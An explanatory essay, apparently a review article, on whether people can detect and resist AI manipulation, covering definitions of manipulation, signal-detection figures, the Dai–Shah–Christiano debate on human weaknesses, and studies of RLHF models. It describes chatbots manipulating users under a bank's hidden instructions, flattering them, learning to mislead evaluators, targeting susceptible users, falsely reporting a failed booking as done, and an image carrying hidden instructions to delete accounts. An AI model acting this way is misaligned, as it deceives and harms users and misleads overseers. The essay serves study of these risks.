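# Can People Recognise and Resist AI Manipulation They Cannot Easily Detect?

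## What manipulation is, and what it means to notice or resist it

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning rather than by engaging it. Salespeople, politicians and relatives have always used it, but philosophers seldom studied it in its own right until recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which traces much of the new interest to worries about online platforms and other technology. Chatbots have added to those worries because people now ask them for advice about money, health and relationships. One argument about advanced AI holds that engineers can keep improving the technical constraints on AI systems, while people cannot reduce their own psychological weaknesses nearly as fast, so human judgement becomes the weak point. Whether that is right depends partly on what "weak" means, because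 a person can fail to notice manipulation and still withstand it, or notice it and give in anyway.

Suppose a woman with £8,000 in a current account asks her bank's chatbot whether she could do something better with her savings. The bank has given the chatbot instructions, which she cannot see, to steer customers towards a high-risk fund that earns the bank a large fee. The chatbot congratulates her on thinking ahead, brings up inflation several times and recommends the fund, all without making a false statement.

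A hidden aim is a goal that an adviser or AI system pursues in a conversation without the user knowing of it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) separates stated intent, such as helping or informing, from hidden intent, such as selling an upgrade or keeping the user talking. Its experiment paired the sample question "Should I start investing?" with an undisclosed commercial aim and a belief for the chatbot to influence: that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

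### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, the broadest of the terms, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and manipulation is one kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also defines the terms this way. It contrasts manipulation with *rational* persuasion, which has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The bank's chatbot would be persuading rationally if it set out the fund's fees and past losses, gave the case for taking some risk, and disclosed what the bank stands to earn. It manipulates the customer when it keeps returning to inflation so that she never asks about losses.

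Deception is a form of manipulation that means deliberately causing a false belief. The bank would be deceiving her if it had the chatbot falsely claim that the fund had never lost money. Coercion restricts a person's options instead of influencing her reasoning. If the bank froze her account until she bought the fund, she could see what was happening but would have little choice.

Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for deliberate changes to the setting in which people choose, such as making one option the default, that leave the other options open. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish nudges that aren't manipulative from those that may be. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people think. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because the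 arrangement works outside customers' awareness and relies on a bias, though the benefit may justify it. By that test, showing a table of fees beside each fund isn't manipulative, but preselecting the risky fund on a form probably is.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. In their view, this distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open. The savings case fits their definition because the woman cannot read the bank's instructions.

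In a 1996 paper summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle treated manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. The woman's attention falls short because she is dwelling on inflation, a real concern, and neglecting the risk of loss, which matters more to her choice. She would still do this even if she knew about the bank's fee.

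In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk of Delft University of Technology defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. On his definition, someone manipulates when he uses some method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it. For example, a bank may pitch a customer a fund that suits her, but it still manipulates her if it would have used the same pitch whether or not the pitch showed her why the fund was suitable. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he switched to "indifference" because the older word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are clever schemers.

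These accounts differ on whether an open guilt trip counts as manipulation. In an example that Klenk borrows from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels the trip. Mike concealed nothing, but most people would still say he manipulated her.

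Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They add that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. By that definition Mike failed as a manipulator, which is odd because he got exactly what he wanted.

On Noggle's account, whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on whose standards count. Mike believes Janice ought to feel extreme guilt, so he doesn't manipulate her if the influencer's own standards apply, as they do in the 1996 version. If the guilt has to be fitting in fact, he probably does. Noggle's 2025 book gives another reason to call it manipulation, because it widens the account to cover any induced mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. Janice makes that mistake if she still thinks she should go but gives in anyway.

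Klenk's definition most easily accounts for Mike's manipulation, since he chose his words for the guilt they would cause. Under the same definition, a father who mentioned the family's worry once, because he thought Janice should consider it, would not be manipulating her. The drawback is that the definition depends on Mike's attitude, which Janice has to guess.

In the other hard case, nobody intends to manipulate the woman. Suppose the bank has nothing to sell and has issued no secret instructions. She announces that she will put all £8,000 into one company's shares, and the chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out because its training rewarded answers that users liked. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Susser and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it requires an intention to influence covertly. Her excessive confidence in the plan is a faulty state of mind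 by Noggle's standards, but his 1996 definition also requires an attempt to produce it.

Klenk's definition also mentions an aim, but its emphasis on indifference makes it easier to apply to systems without intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can call a system manipulative to the extent that the way it operates reflects no concern for how its influence works, or one can fault its designers for taking too little care. Other philosophers say such systems manipulate only in a looser sense. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards for both than people ordinarily apply to one another. Because the system has no intention, the woman with the savings has no hidden aim to find. If she checks whether anyone profits from the advice, she will correctly conclude that nobody does, and she may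 then trust the flattery more.

Klenk also objects to the hidden-influence view in general. If manipulation must stay hidden, then a car buyer who sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride has not been manipulated or even faced manipulation, and whether the salesman's appeal counts as manipulation depends on how alert or lucky the buyer was. Klenk thinks this puts the responsibility in the wrong place, because it encourages people to blame victims for not noticing and governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

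Hiddenness should also be kept out of the definition because including it would rule out, before anyone had looked, that people can be manipulated by an influence they have noticed. Susser and colleagues hold that once people learn of an influence, the knowledge becomes a regular part of how they decide. Klenk answers with Zaire, an imaginary expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and does her best to ignore it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. An invented case can't show how often this happens, but the disagreement is about psychology, and experiments can inform it. Defining manipulation by what it does to reasoning, whether openly or in secret, leaves the question open to them.

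### Four things to notice

People who think manipulation is always hidden still have to specify what is hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. If it were the last, any unlabelled AI-written message would count as manipulative. False statements are a fourth thing a person may fail to notice, and the savings case shows that the four have little to do with each other.

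*That the speaker is a machine.* The woman knows this already. A label reading "AI assistant" would give her no help with the fund.

*That a statement is false.* She could check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

She could notice *that a tactic is in use*, because the compliment and the repeated talk of inflation are on the screen. Some tactics are blatant. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that goes through a user's purchases and produces the line "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Milder tactics are harder to identify because honest advisers also compliment their clients and mention inflation.

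To notice *that there is a hidden aim*, she would have to infer the bank's instruction, which appears nowhere in the conversation. She might infer it from the way the same fund keeps coming up, or from knowing how banks make money.

Evidence about one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, people who do poorly at telling machine-written text from human text might still notice a sales motive behind accurate advice.

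### Noticing and resisting

Detection means correctly judging that a message or conversation is deceptive or manipulative. Resistance means not being moved towards the manipulator's goal, whether or not one noticed the manipulation. In ordinary life, people do both, only one, or neither. For example, a waiter who earns a commission on an expensive wine might recommend it to four diners as his personal favourite. One diner might notice the manipulation and decline the wine, another might notice but be persuaded anyway, a third might not notice and be persuaded, and the fourth might not notice but still decline.

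| | Moved | Not moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed** | She guesses that he earns a commission, and orders the bottle anyway so as not to look mean. | He guesses that the waiter earns a commission, and orders the house wine. |
| **Not noticed** | He takes it for friendly advice and orders the bottle. | She takes it for friendly advice, but she is driving and orders water. |

Detecting the tactic doesn't help the diner who doesn't want to look mean. The driver doesn't notice it, but a rule that has nothing to do with waiters protects her completely. A saver who never buys a financial product on the day someone recommends it is protected in the same way, at least against a single conversation. People who cannot spot manipulation are therefore not necessarily defenceless against it.

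Researchers often measure belief shift by asking people to rate a claim from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation and taking the difference. Some of that shift may come from good arguments. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy". Their study gave a model covert goals and compared its effects with those of static information cards.

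They also distinguish two harms. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and they hold that it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that damages her interests. If the woman buys the risky fund and profits from it, she has suffered process harm but not outcome harm. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

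### Hits, false alarms and rarity

A suspicious person can catch many manipulators without being good at telling them apart from honest people. Suppose a researcher shows two judges 100 conversations, 50 with a hidden aim and 50 without. Anna flags 30 of the manipulative conversations (hits) and 10 of the honest ones (false alarms). Ben flags 45 of each. He catches 15 more manipulative conversations than Anna, but his verdicts are worthless because he flags honest conversations just as often.

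Sensitivity is how well a judge tells deceptive or manipulative cases from honest ones, apart from how suspicious the judge is overall. Response bias is the judge's general readiness to give one verdict or the other, whatever the case. Anna has some sensitivity and leans towards "honest". Ben has only bias. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for judgements of this kind, expresses sensitivity as

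d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell the cases apart at all.

Now suppose the researcher warns Anna that some chatbots have hidden aims, and she goes through a comparable set.

| | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | d′ |
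|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 10 | 70 | 1.09 |
| Anna, after the warning | 40 | 20 | 70 | 1.09 |
| Ben | 45 | 45 | 50 | 0 |

After the warning, Anna catches a third more manipulation, but her false alarms have doubled and her sensitivity has not changed. Counting only her hits would hide this. The warning made her more suspicious without making her better at telling what is manipulative from what is not. That may still be useful where missing manipulation does far more harm than doubting something needlessly.

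How likely a flag is to be correct depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are deceptive or manipulative. In the researcher's set the base rate was 50%, and three-quarters of Anna's original flags were correct (30 out of 40). If only 10 conversations in 1,000 had a hidden aim, then at the same rates she would catch 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag 198 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 3% of her flags would be correct. After the warning, that figure would drop to 2%. Somebody who trusted every conversation would be right about 990 of the 1,000 but would miss all 10 that had a hidden aim.

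A low average can mislead, however, because hidden aims needn't be spread evenly across chatbots. An operator who writes a secret instruction into a product can put it into every conversation. If the bank in the savings case does this, the base rate is 100% for its customers and zero for those of an honest competitor. It is therefore more useful for the woman to judge the firm and what it gains from the advice, but one friendly conversation about inflation gives her very little evidence about either.

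## The argument that people are harder to improve than technical constraints

In full, the asymmetry argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Engineers can inspect, test and improve the technical constraints on an AI system.
2. People cannot reduce their own psychological weaknesses at a comparable pace.
3. A capable AI system can find those weaknesses and use them.
4. People will not reliably notice when it does.
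5. People cannot resist what they do not notice.

*Conclusion:* as the constraints get better, human judgement becomes the weakness that limits how safe people are.

In the savings example, the bank's engineers can, within a few weeks, stop the chatbot from inventing facts about the fund and run thousands of trial conversations to check that it doesn't. The customer cannot make herself less fond of compliments that quickly. If the chatbot was trained on earlier conversations in which talk of inflation persuaded people like her, it will keep bringing up inflation, and she will take this for friendly advice and buy the fund.

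Premises 1 and 2 compare rates of improvement, which doesn't settle whether people or constraints are weaker today. Suppose constraints fail 10% of the time, engineers halve that figure every year, and people's failure rate stays at 2%. Human judgement then becomes the larger risk only in the third year. That 2% would probably rise, though, because a person who hasn't changed will fail more often as the systems she talks to get better at exploiting her. Constraints have the same problem. A filter that stopped last year's model may not stop this year's, so engineers have to improve filters faster than models improve at getting past them.

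Premise 5 is false as it stands. The diner who ordered water because she was driving resisted a sales pitch she never noticed. A more careful version would be that people resist manipulation less often when they don't notice it. Experiments can test this, but even if it is true, it makes human failure more likely, not certain. Premise 4 is too vague, because a person may notice that a text came from a machine and still miss the hidden aim behind it.

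### People as badly tested systems

Encryption shows a similar pattern. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier recalls that academics broke ciphers they had previously thought secure, and that this research informed the design of later ones. Outside academic papers, however, attackers mostly bypass the encryption, because everything around it is much less secure. This supports the general form of the asymmetry argument, since strengthening the strongest part of a system soon stops helping. It doesn't show that people are the weak part, because the system around a cipher also includes other software and hardware.

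In December 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that many AI safety problems are likely to have counterparts in humans, which he called "human safety problems". He concluded that designers shouldn't start by assuming that people are safe and then try to prove that an AI system trained by those people is safe too.

Dai had two technical problems in mind, adversarial examples and distributional shift. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that an image classifier mislabels it. Distributional shift happens when a system meets situations unlike those it learned from and its answers stop making sense. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of either problem. He had previously thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The parallel with machine learning made him more pessimistic,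 because it suggested that people may behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs and badly everywhere around it. If he is right, an AI system could easily find an argument or offer that makes someone act badly.

In one of Dai's examples, a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and the player must decide whether she may switch it off. She must also consider whether saving the game first matters if she never plans to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures live on in another copy. Dai argued that gut feelings formed in ordinary life can't be trusted on such questions. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

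Even an AI system trying to help could push people out of the conditions where their values work. It might give them power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral development could keep up. It might offer them pleasures that are harder to resist than today's video games and social media. By trying to find out what its users most want, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples. A user who asked for moral arguments might get some that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepted that new addictions would appear without AI, but he expected that with AI, addictive technologies would develop faster than people learned to handle them, which is close to premise 2. As with the flattering chatbot, nobody in these cases has a hidden aim.

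Dai also expected people to use AI systems to change one another's values on purpose, and he thought attackers would have the easier job. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the view or begun to act in the attacker's interest, while a defender has no equally simple test for telling manipulation from useful information. To avoid manipulation, someone could cut off all outside contact, even with friends, who might be passing on what another AI system had told them, but she would then lose the conversations through which people improve their moral views.

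The defence is easier for people whose values are simple and fixed. A man who is certain that only the glory of his god matters doesn't think his values need further development, so he can tell his AI system to block every message that might change them. A woman who is still working out how much animal suffering matters can't do this, because she would block some of the messages she needs to read. The man is harder to manipulate, but few people would call him a better judge. Someone can therefore become more resistant without reasoning better, and it isn't obvious that premise 2 should count this as an improvement.

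Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked Dai why the corruption of values deserved more attention than other harms that competing AI systems might cause. Dai replied that very capable systems might avoid most of those harms by cooperating, but on terms that would reflect the balance of power, which may favour people with simple values. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018) called this plausible but took no firm position.

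All of this is argument by analogy, and Dai himself later asked for empirical evidence of how serious human safety problems are.

### Whether people can check their own reasoning

Shah thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, which should help them notice when they face the human equivalent of an adversarial example. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong outside familiar environments, but he wasn't convinced that careful reasoning would. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in settings very unlike those humans evolved in, whereas machine-learning models go wrong on inputs very close to their training data.

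Dai replied that explicit reasoning might reach correct judgements given enough time and discussion with friendly people, but is often wrong in the short and medium run. Perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach correct judgements this way. He also suspected that some arguments mislead careful reasoning in the way that altered images mislead a classifier.

Dai did accept that intuition and reasoning check each other. When they disagree, people feel confused, and the confusion is a warning. The woman with the savings might check the fund's figures, find them attractive, and still feel uneasy. This safeguard fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as can happen when she badly wants the plan to work. It also fails if she is so sure of one that she ignores the other. Dai thought it was good enough to stop human manipulators much of the time, although he suggested cults and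 conspiracy theories as possible exceptions. He doubted that it would hold up under "heavier optimization power", for example against a system that could compare many messages and send the one most likely to work.

Dai then asked whether anyone had tried to protect machine-learning systems by having different kinds of system check each other. According to Shah, adversarial examples that fool one deep-learning model tend to fool models of other designs too, so combining several of them mostly doesn't help. Methods quite unlike deep learning seemed harder to fool. For people too, a second check is useful only if it fails in different cases from the first. The woman's hopes about her money influence both her intuition and her reasoning, so a friend with nothing to gain would be a more independent check than her own second thoughts.

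One commenter, cousin_it, disagreed that reflection was the safeguard, arguing that reflection is the dangerous part and that instinct keeps it in check. For example, someone's theory of society might require killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while his gut tells him that this is wrong. Dai answered with the computer game, where the gut has little to go on, and later concluded that instinct and reflection should check each other. A manipulator can attack either one, since compliments work mainly on instinct and clever arguments work on reflection.

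Another commenter argued that if people can never tell that an argument has corrupted their values, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can tell, they are already immune. This dilemma ignores that someone may see through an argument a month later, or only after a friend points out the flaw. When her first annual statement arrives, the woman with the savings may realise that she neglected the risk of loss, but too late to avoid that year's losses.

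### Remedies for people and remedies for software

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose approach to alignment relied on human judgement, accepted that some inputs make people behave badly. He also thought deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he didn't think the comparison with software security helped much in finding solutions, because the remedies are so different. His suggestions included studying which pressures corrupt people's values and building AI systems that are better at helping people work out what they want. Governments and companies could change institutions and policies, and designers of potentially manipulative products could choose better default settings. People could also give more influence to those who are unusually wise. Several of these remedies would work without changing anyone's psychology.

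Premise 2 may be true of the general public but false of a small, carefully selected staff. Shah hoped that training could remove the weaknesses of people who supervise AI systems. Christiano thought that training could help supervisors, but that most of their weaknesses would remain, so developers should also use human judgement in ways that tolerate those weaknesses. Training supervisors wouldn't solve the problem for users, because if a system is supposed to help a user get what she wants, nobody can replace her with a trained expert.

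In a later exchange, Christiano questioned whether attackers have the advantage. He imagined AI filters that read each message before the recipient does. An attacker who generates many messages and picks the most manipulative one has to predict how each would affect the target. A defender with an equally capable system can make the same prediction, so recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as producing one.

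Dai's counterexample was an ordinary-looking conversation about ethics that an attacker had optimised to lead Christiano to a particular conclusion. It might contain a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his AI system could recognise. Christiano granted that the system would see only the messages the attacker had chosen, not the discarded ones, so it might be unable to tell whether he was being led or was following good reasons. After several such messages, though, the system might notice that the errors all pushed in the same direction.

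Their disagreement depends partly on whether anyone knows what a good conclusion would look like. A filter could check the bank's advice about an investment fund against the fund's fees and past losses, but ethics may have no comparable standard. Christiano's argument also requires both sides to have equally capable AI systems, and the bank's may be far better than its customer's.

### The weakest-link sum

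A short calculation shows why people find the asymmetry argument persuasive. Suppose the bank's safeguards have a 10% chance of failing and its customer has a 20% chance of making a serious misjudgement. If either failure is enough to cause harm, and neither makes the other more likely, she escapes harm only when both the safeguards and her judgement hold up. The chance of harm is therefore

1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 28%

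If engineers cut the technical chance from 10% to 1%, the total falls only from 28% to 20.8%, a reduction of about a quarter. Even perfect safeguards would leave 20%, whereas halving the human chance alone would bring the total down to 19%.

The result is very different if harm requires both failures. If the safeguard is a filter meant to stop the chatbot from steering customers at all, the customer is harmed only when the filter fails and she falls for what gets through, which happens 2% of the time (0.10 × 0.20).

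| Technical failure | Human failure | Harm if either is enough | Harm if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 20.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 1% |

If it takes both, making the safeguards ten times better makes the customer ten times safer, even though her judgement hasn't improved.

The asymmetry argument is strongest for manipulation that the safeguards were never meant to stop. When the chatbot follows the bank's secret instruction exactly, it may break none of the constraints the bank wanted, and the customer has only her own judgement to protect her. People are in the same position when a manipulator uses his own AI system, as Dai feared, because other people's engineers can't control it. The argument is much weaker where designers have tried to keep manipulation from reaching people.

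In many cases the two kinds of failure are not independent, because technical design partly determines what people are exposed to. Suppose the customer misjudges 15% of the time when the safeguards hold and 65% of the time when they fail. If the safeguards fail 10% of the time, she misjudges 20% of the time overall (0.90 × 15% + 0.10 × 65%). If engineers cut the safeguards' failure rate to 1%, she misjudges 15.5% of the time, although her own judgement has not improved. People also choose the constraints, read the test results and decide when a system is ready for release, so anyone who can manipulate these people can weaken the safeguards too.

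Small chances grow over many conversations. If a person has a 1% chance of giving in each time, then over 100 independent conversations her chance of giving in at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But conversations with the same person are not independent. Suppose one person in 100 gives in every time and the other 99 never do. The average is still 1% per conversation, yet after 100 conversations only 1% of people have given in. The true figure could lie anywhere between this and the figure for independent conversations, depending on how much susceptibility varies from person to person. The chance of giving in can also change with experience. Someone who lost money after the tenth conversation may be more careful in the eleventh, while a chatbot that keeps a record of earlier conversations may be able to use it to manipulate them more effectively.

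A widely used model creates another kind of dependence, this time between users, because they all talk to the same system. If a million users each have an independent 1% chance of giving in to manipulation, about 10,000 of them will. If they all share one weakness and the model has a 1% chance of exploiting it, there is a 99% chance that nobody gives in and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average is 10,000 in both cases. In an election, the shared weakness would be far more dangerous, because 10,000 scattered mistakes may cancel out or change nothing, while a million mistakes in the same direction could decide the result.

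The calculation also leaves out the chance to reverse a lapse. A customer who has two weeks to cancel can give in and then change her mind without losing anything.

### How far engineers can improve the constraints

Premise 1 is most convincing for ordinary software. A programmer can find the faulty line, correct it, test the correction and send it to every copy. A chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, however, is spread across billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so there is no single line to correct. Engineers can train the model to flatter less and measure the result, but they can't confirm that the tendency is gone by inspecting the model.

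*Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on building machine-learning products, describes learned models as unreliable components. It warns that developers cannot ensure many security properties in the model alone, and that some of these properties may not be realistic at all. In one of its examples, someone might hide text in an image to instruct the model that checks a website's images to delete user accounts. If the developers can't make the model immune to such instructions, they can still deny it permission to delete accounts, which would make the website much safer even though the model would be as easy to fool as before. A waiting period similarly protects a saver who can't see through a sales pitch. Models and people are both components that nobody knows how to make fully reliable, so the contrast between premises 1 and 2 is less sharp than it first appears.

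Someone also has to want the improvement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch machine-learning systems. CSET's *Securing AI* adds that many systems adapt to each user, so one person's copy may have a weakness that others lack, which makes it harder to verify that any of them is secure. In the savings case, the bank could delete its secret instruction in a minute but is unwilling to, because it earns a large fee from the fund.

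Engineers still have an advantage because they can put the same question to a model thousands of times, change something, and try again from the same starting version. A person remembers the earlier attempts, so testing changes how she responds. When engineers find a correction that works, they can often copy it to many systems overnight, whereas each person has to learn a lesson for herself. Premise 1 is safer as a claim that constraints are easier to test and copy than as a claim that they will steadily improve.

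### What it would mean for people to improve

Premise 2 sounds most plausible when it is about *individuals*. The woman with the savings could learn in an afternoon how funds charge fees, but she may forget it when she is tired or flattered, and her neighbour would have to learn it separately. A *culture* can improve without everyone working things out alone. Because they have heard warnings, many people distrust emails from strangers offering them a fortune, though few of them have ever fallen for one. Such warnings usually come late, because some people have to fall for a trick before anyone can warn the rest.

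*Tools* are a harder case for the asymmetry argument. A price-comparison site could show the woman that the bank's fund is expensive, and an AI assistant working for her could point out that the chatbot never mentioned losses. These tools are technical, so engineers may be able to improve them as fast as they improve the constraints. A defender of premise 2 could reply that her own psychology hasn't changed, but the conclusion is about human judgement in practice, and her unaided judgement may matter very little if she always consults a good assistant before investing. However, the assistant could have a hidden aim of its own, and she would then need to detect manipulation by the assistant instead.

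*Institutions* can protect people who notice nothing. A regulator could forbid banks to pay for recommendations through hidden fees, or make them wait a week before completing a sale. Commercial aviation shows how much such arrangements can achieve. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights. At that rate, someone who takes 100 flights has roughly a 1 in 160,000 chance of being in a fatal accident, compared with the 63% in the conversation example. Fatalities per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold as aircraft, procedures and training improved, though pilots presumably did not become a hundred times less prone to error.

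That improvement took 50 years, so the risk halved about every seven and a half years. Windows on Theory uses the example to warn that institutions adapt too slowly for anyone to rely on existing ones to keep AI safe. The warning supports a weaker form of premise 2, in which people and their arrangements can improve a great deal but may not do so in time. Some changes could happen much faster, though. A government that already knew which sales practices to forbid could pass the law in a year or two. Finding out what to forbid may take longer, especially if the practices keep changing.

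AI might also help people improve faster. Dai, whose posts provide much of the case against human judgement, saw AI development as a potentially huge opportunity to address human safety problems. AI systems could support the moral and philosophical reflection that people already use to correct themselves. He also suggested transferring power from humans, who are probably unsafe, to new AI systems designed from the start to be safe. People would then make fewer of the decisions that a manipulator could influence, but they would first have to judge correctly that the new systems deserved the power.

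## How AI systems come to exploit human weaknesses

According to Premise 3, a capable AI system can find people's psychological weaknesses and use them. Developers already train chatbots on human approval, which can reward a chatbot for exploiting a weakness even if nobody set out to find it.

### Training on approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a chatbot's answers, or say which of two they prefer. Having people rate every answer in training would cost too much, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

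A rating records how good an answer looked to the rater, and an answer can look better because it contains fewer mistakes or because its mistakes are harder to see. Training rewards both, so a chatbot can learn to mislead people without anyone asking it to. If raters tend to trust a confident tone, the reward model will score confident answers higher, and the chatbot will sound more confident even when it is wrong. On a hard question, sounding confident may be a much easier way to raise the score than answering correctly.

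Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about savings and gets 600 of them right. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Training then corrects none of the wrong answers but makes them more convincing, so raters approve 70% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 1,000) | 600 | 600 |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 540 | 540 |
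| Wrong answers that raters approve | 160 | 280 |
| Overall approval | 70% | 82% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 23% | 34% |

The developer sees approval rise by 12 percentage points, although the chatbot answers no more questions correctly than before. The same raters have become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. They now reject 30% of the wrong answers, down from 60%, and still reject 10% of the correct ones, so their sensitivity (d′) has halved from 1.53 to 0.76.

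In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with real evaluators. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, but its accuracy had barely improved.

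Most of the evaluators' mistakes were of the kind in the table. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers about passages before RLHF and 65% afterwards. For faulty programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. With a different reward model, built from the general preferences of chatbot users, the figure for passages rose from 47% to 70%. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

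Before RLHF, a model giving a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up, including statistics, was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

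Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people much less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from the training method itself. The programming result is less direct evidence about human ratings, because the reward there was an automatic check of whether a program passed two very simple tests. The team chose this check because students in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators given a whole afternoon would have caught more errors. Still, few people spend that long checking a chatbot's answer, and the models exploited ordinary weaknesses, namely lack of time and reliance on shortcuts.

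### Singling out susceptible users

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Users reveal much more about themselves, and many chatbots let them rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on such ratings, with another language model simulating the users.

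In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up to sensible advice, but a few "gameable" users gave one when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It identified them by the character traits in their background descriptions. Some of these descriptions portrayed the user as gullible, but the result didn't depend on that.

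This kind of manipulation is hard for a developer to find. When 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a gameable user (0.98¹⁰⁰). Standard tests for flattery and abusive language didn't help either, since the model trained with this share of gameable users scored about the same as before training.

Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When the team added ordinary safety examples to the training data, the model did better on the standard tests but was not much less harmful in the therapy conversations. The team also used another model to screen out harmful conversations before training. This worked in some settings but backfired in one where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Without screening, the chatbot had falsely reported that the booking had gone through. With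 screening, it began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The user would soon have discovered the false report, whereas the steering that replaced it contained no false statement.

No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the rules by which gameable users gave approval, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people have such a weakness. It does show that training can teach a chatbot to find a weakness that only a few people have, if those people reveal it in conversation and reward the chatbot for exploiting it.

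### Flattery that passes for fairness

Flattery is the best-studied case of real users rewarding a chatbot for something that may not be good for them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which attributes sycophancy partly to RLHF, points out that a user will probably get an encouraging reply whether they ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 were sycophantic on average across 30 tasks without being instructed to flatter.

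*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of a set of quarrels in which members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

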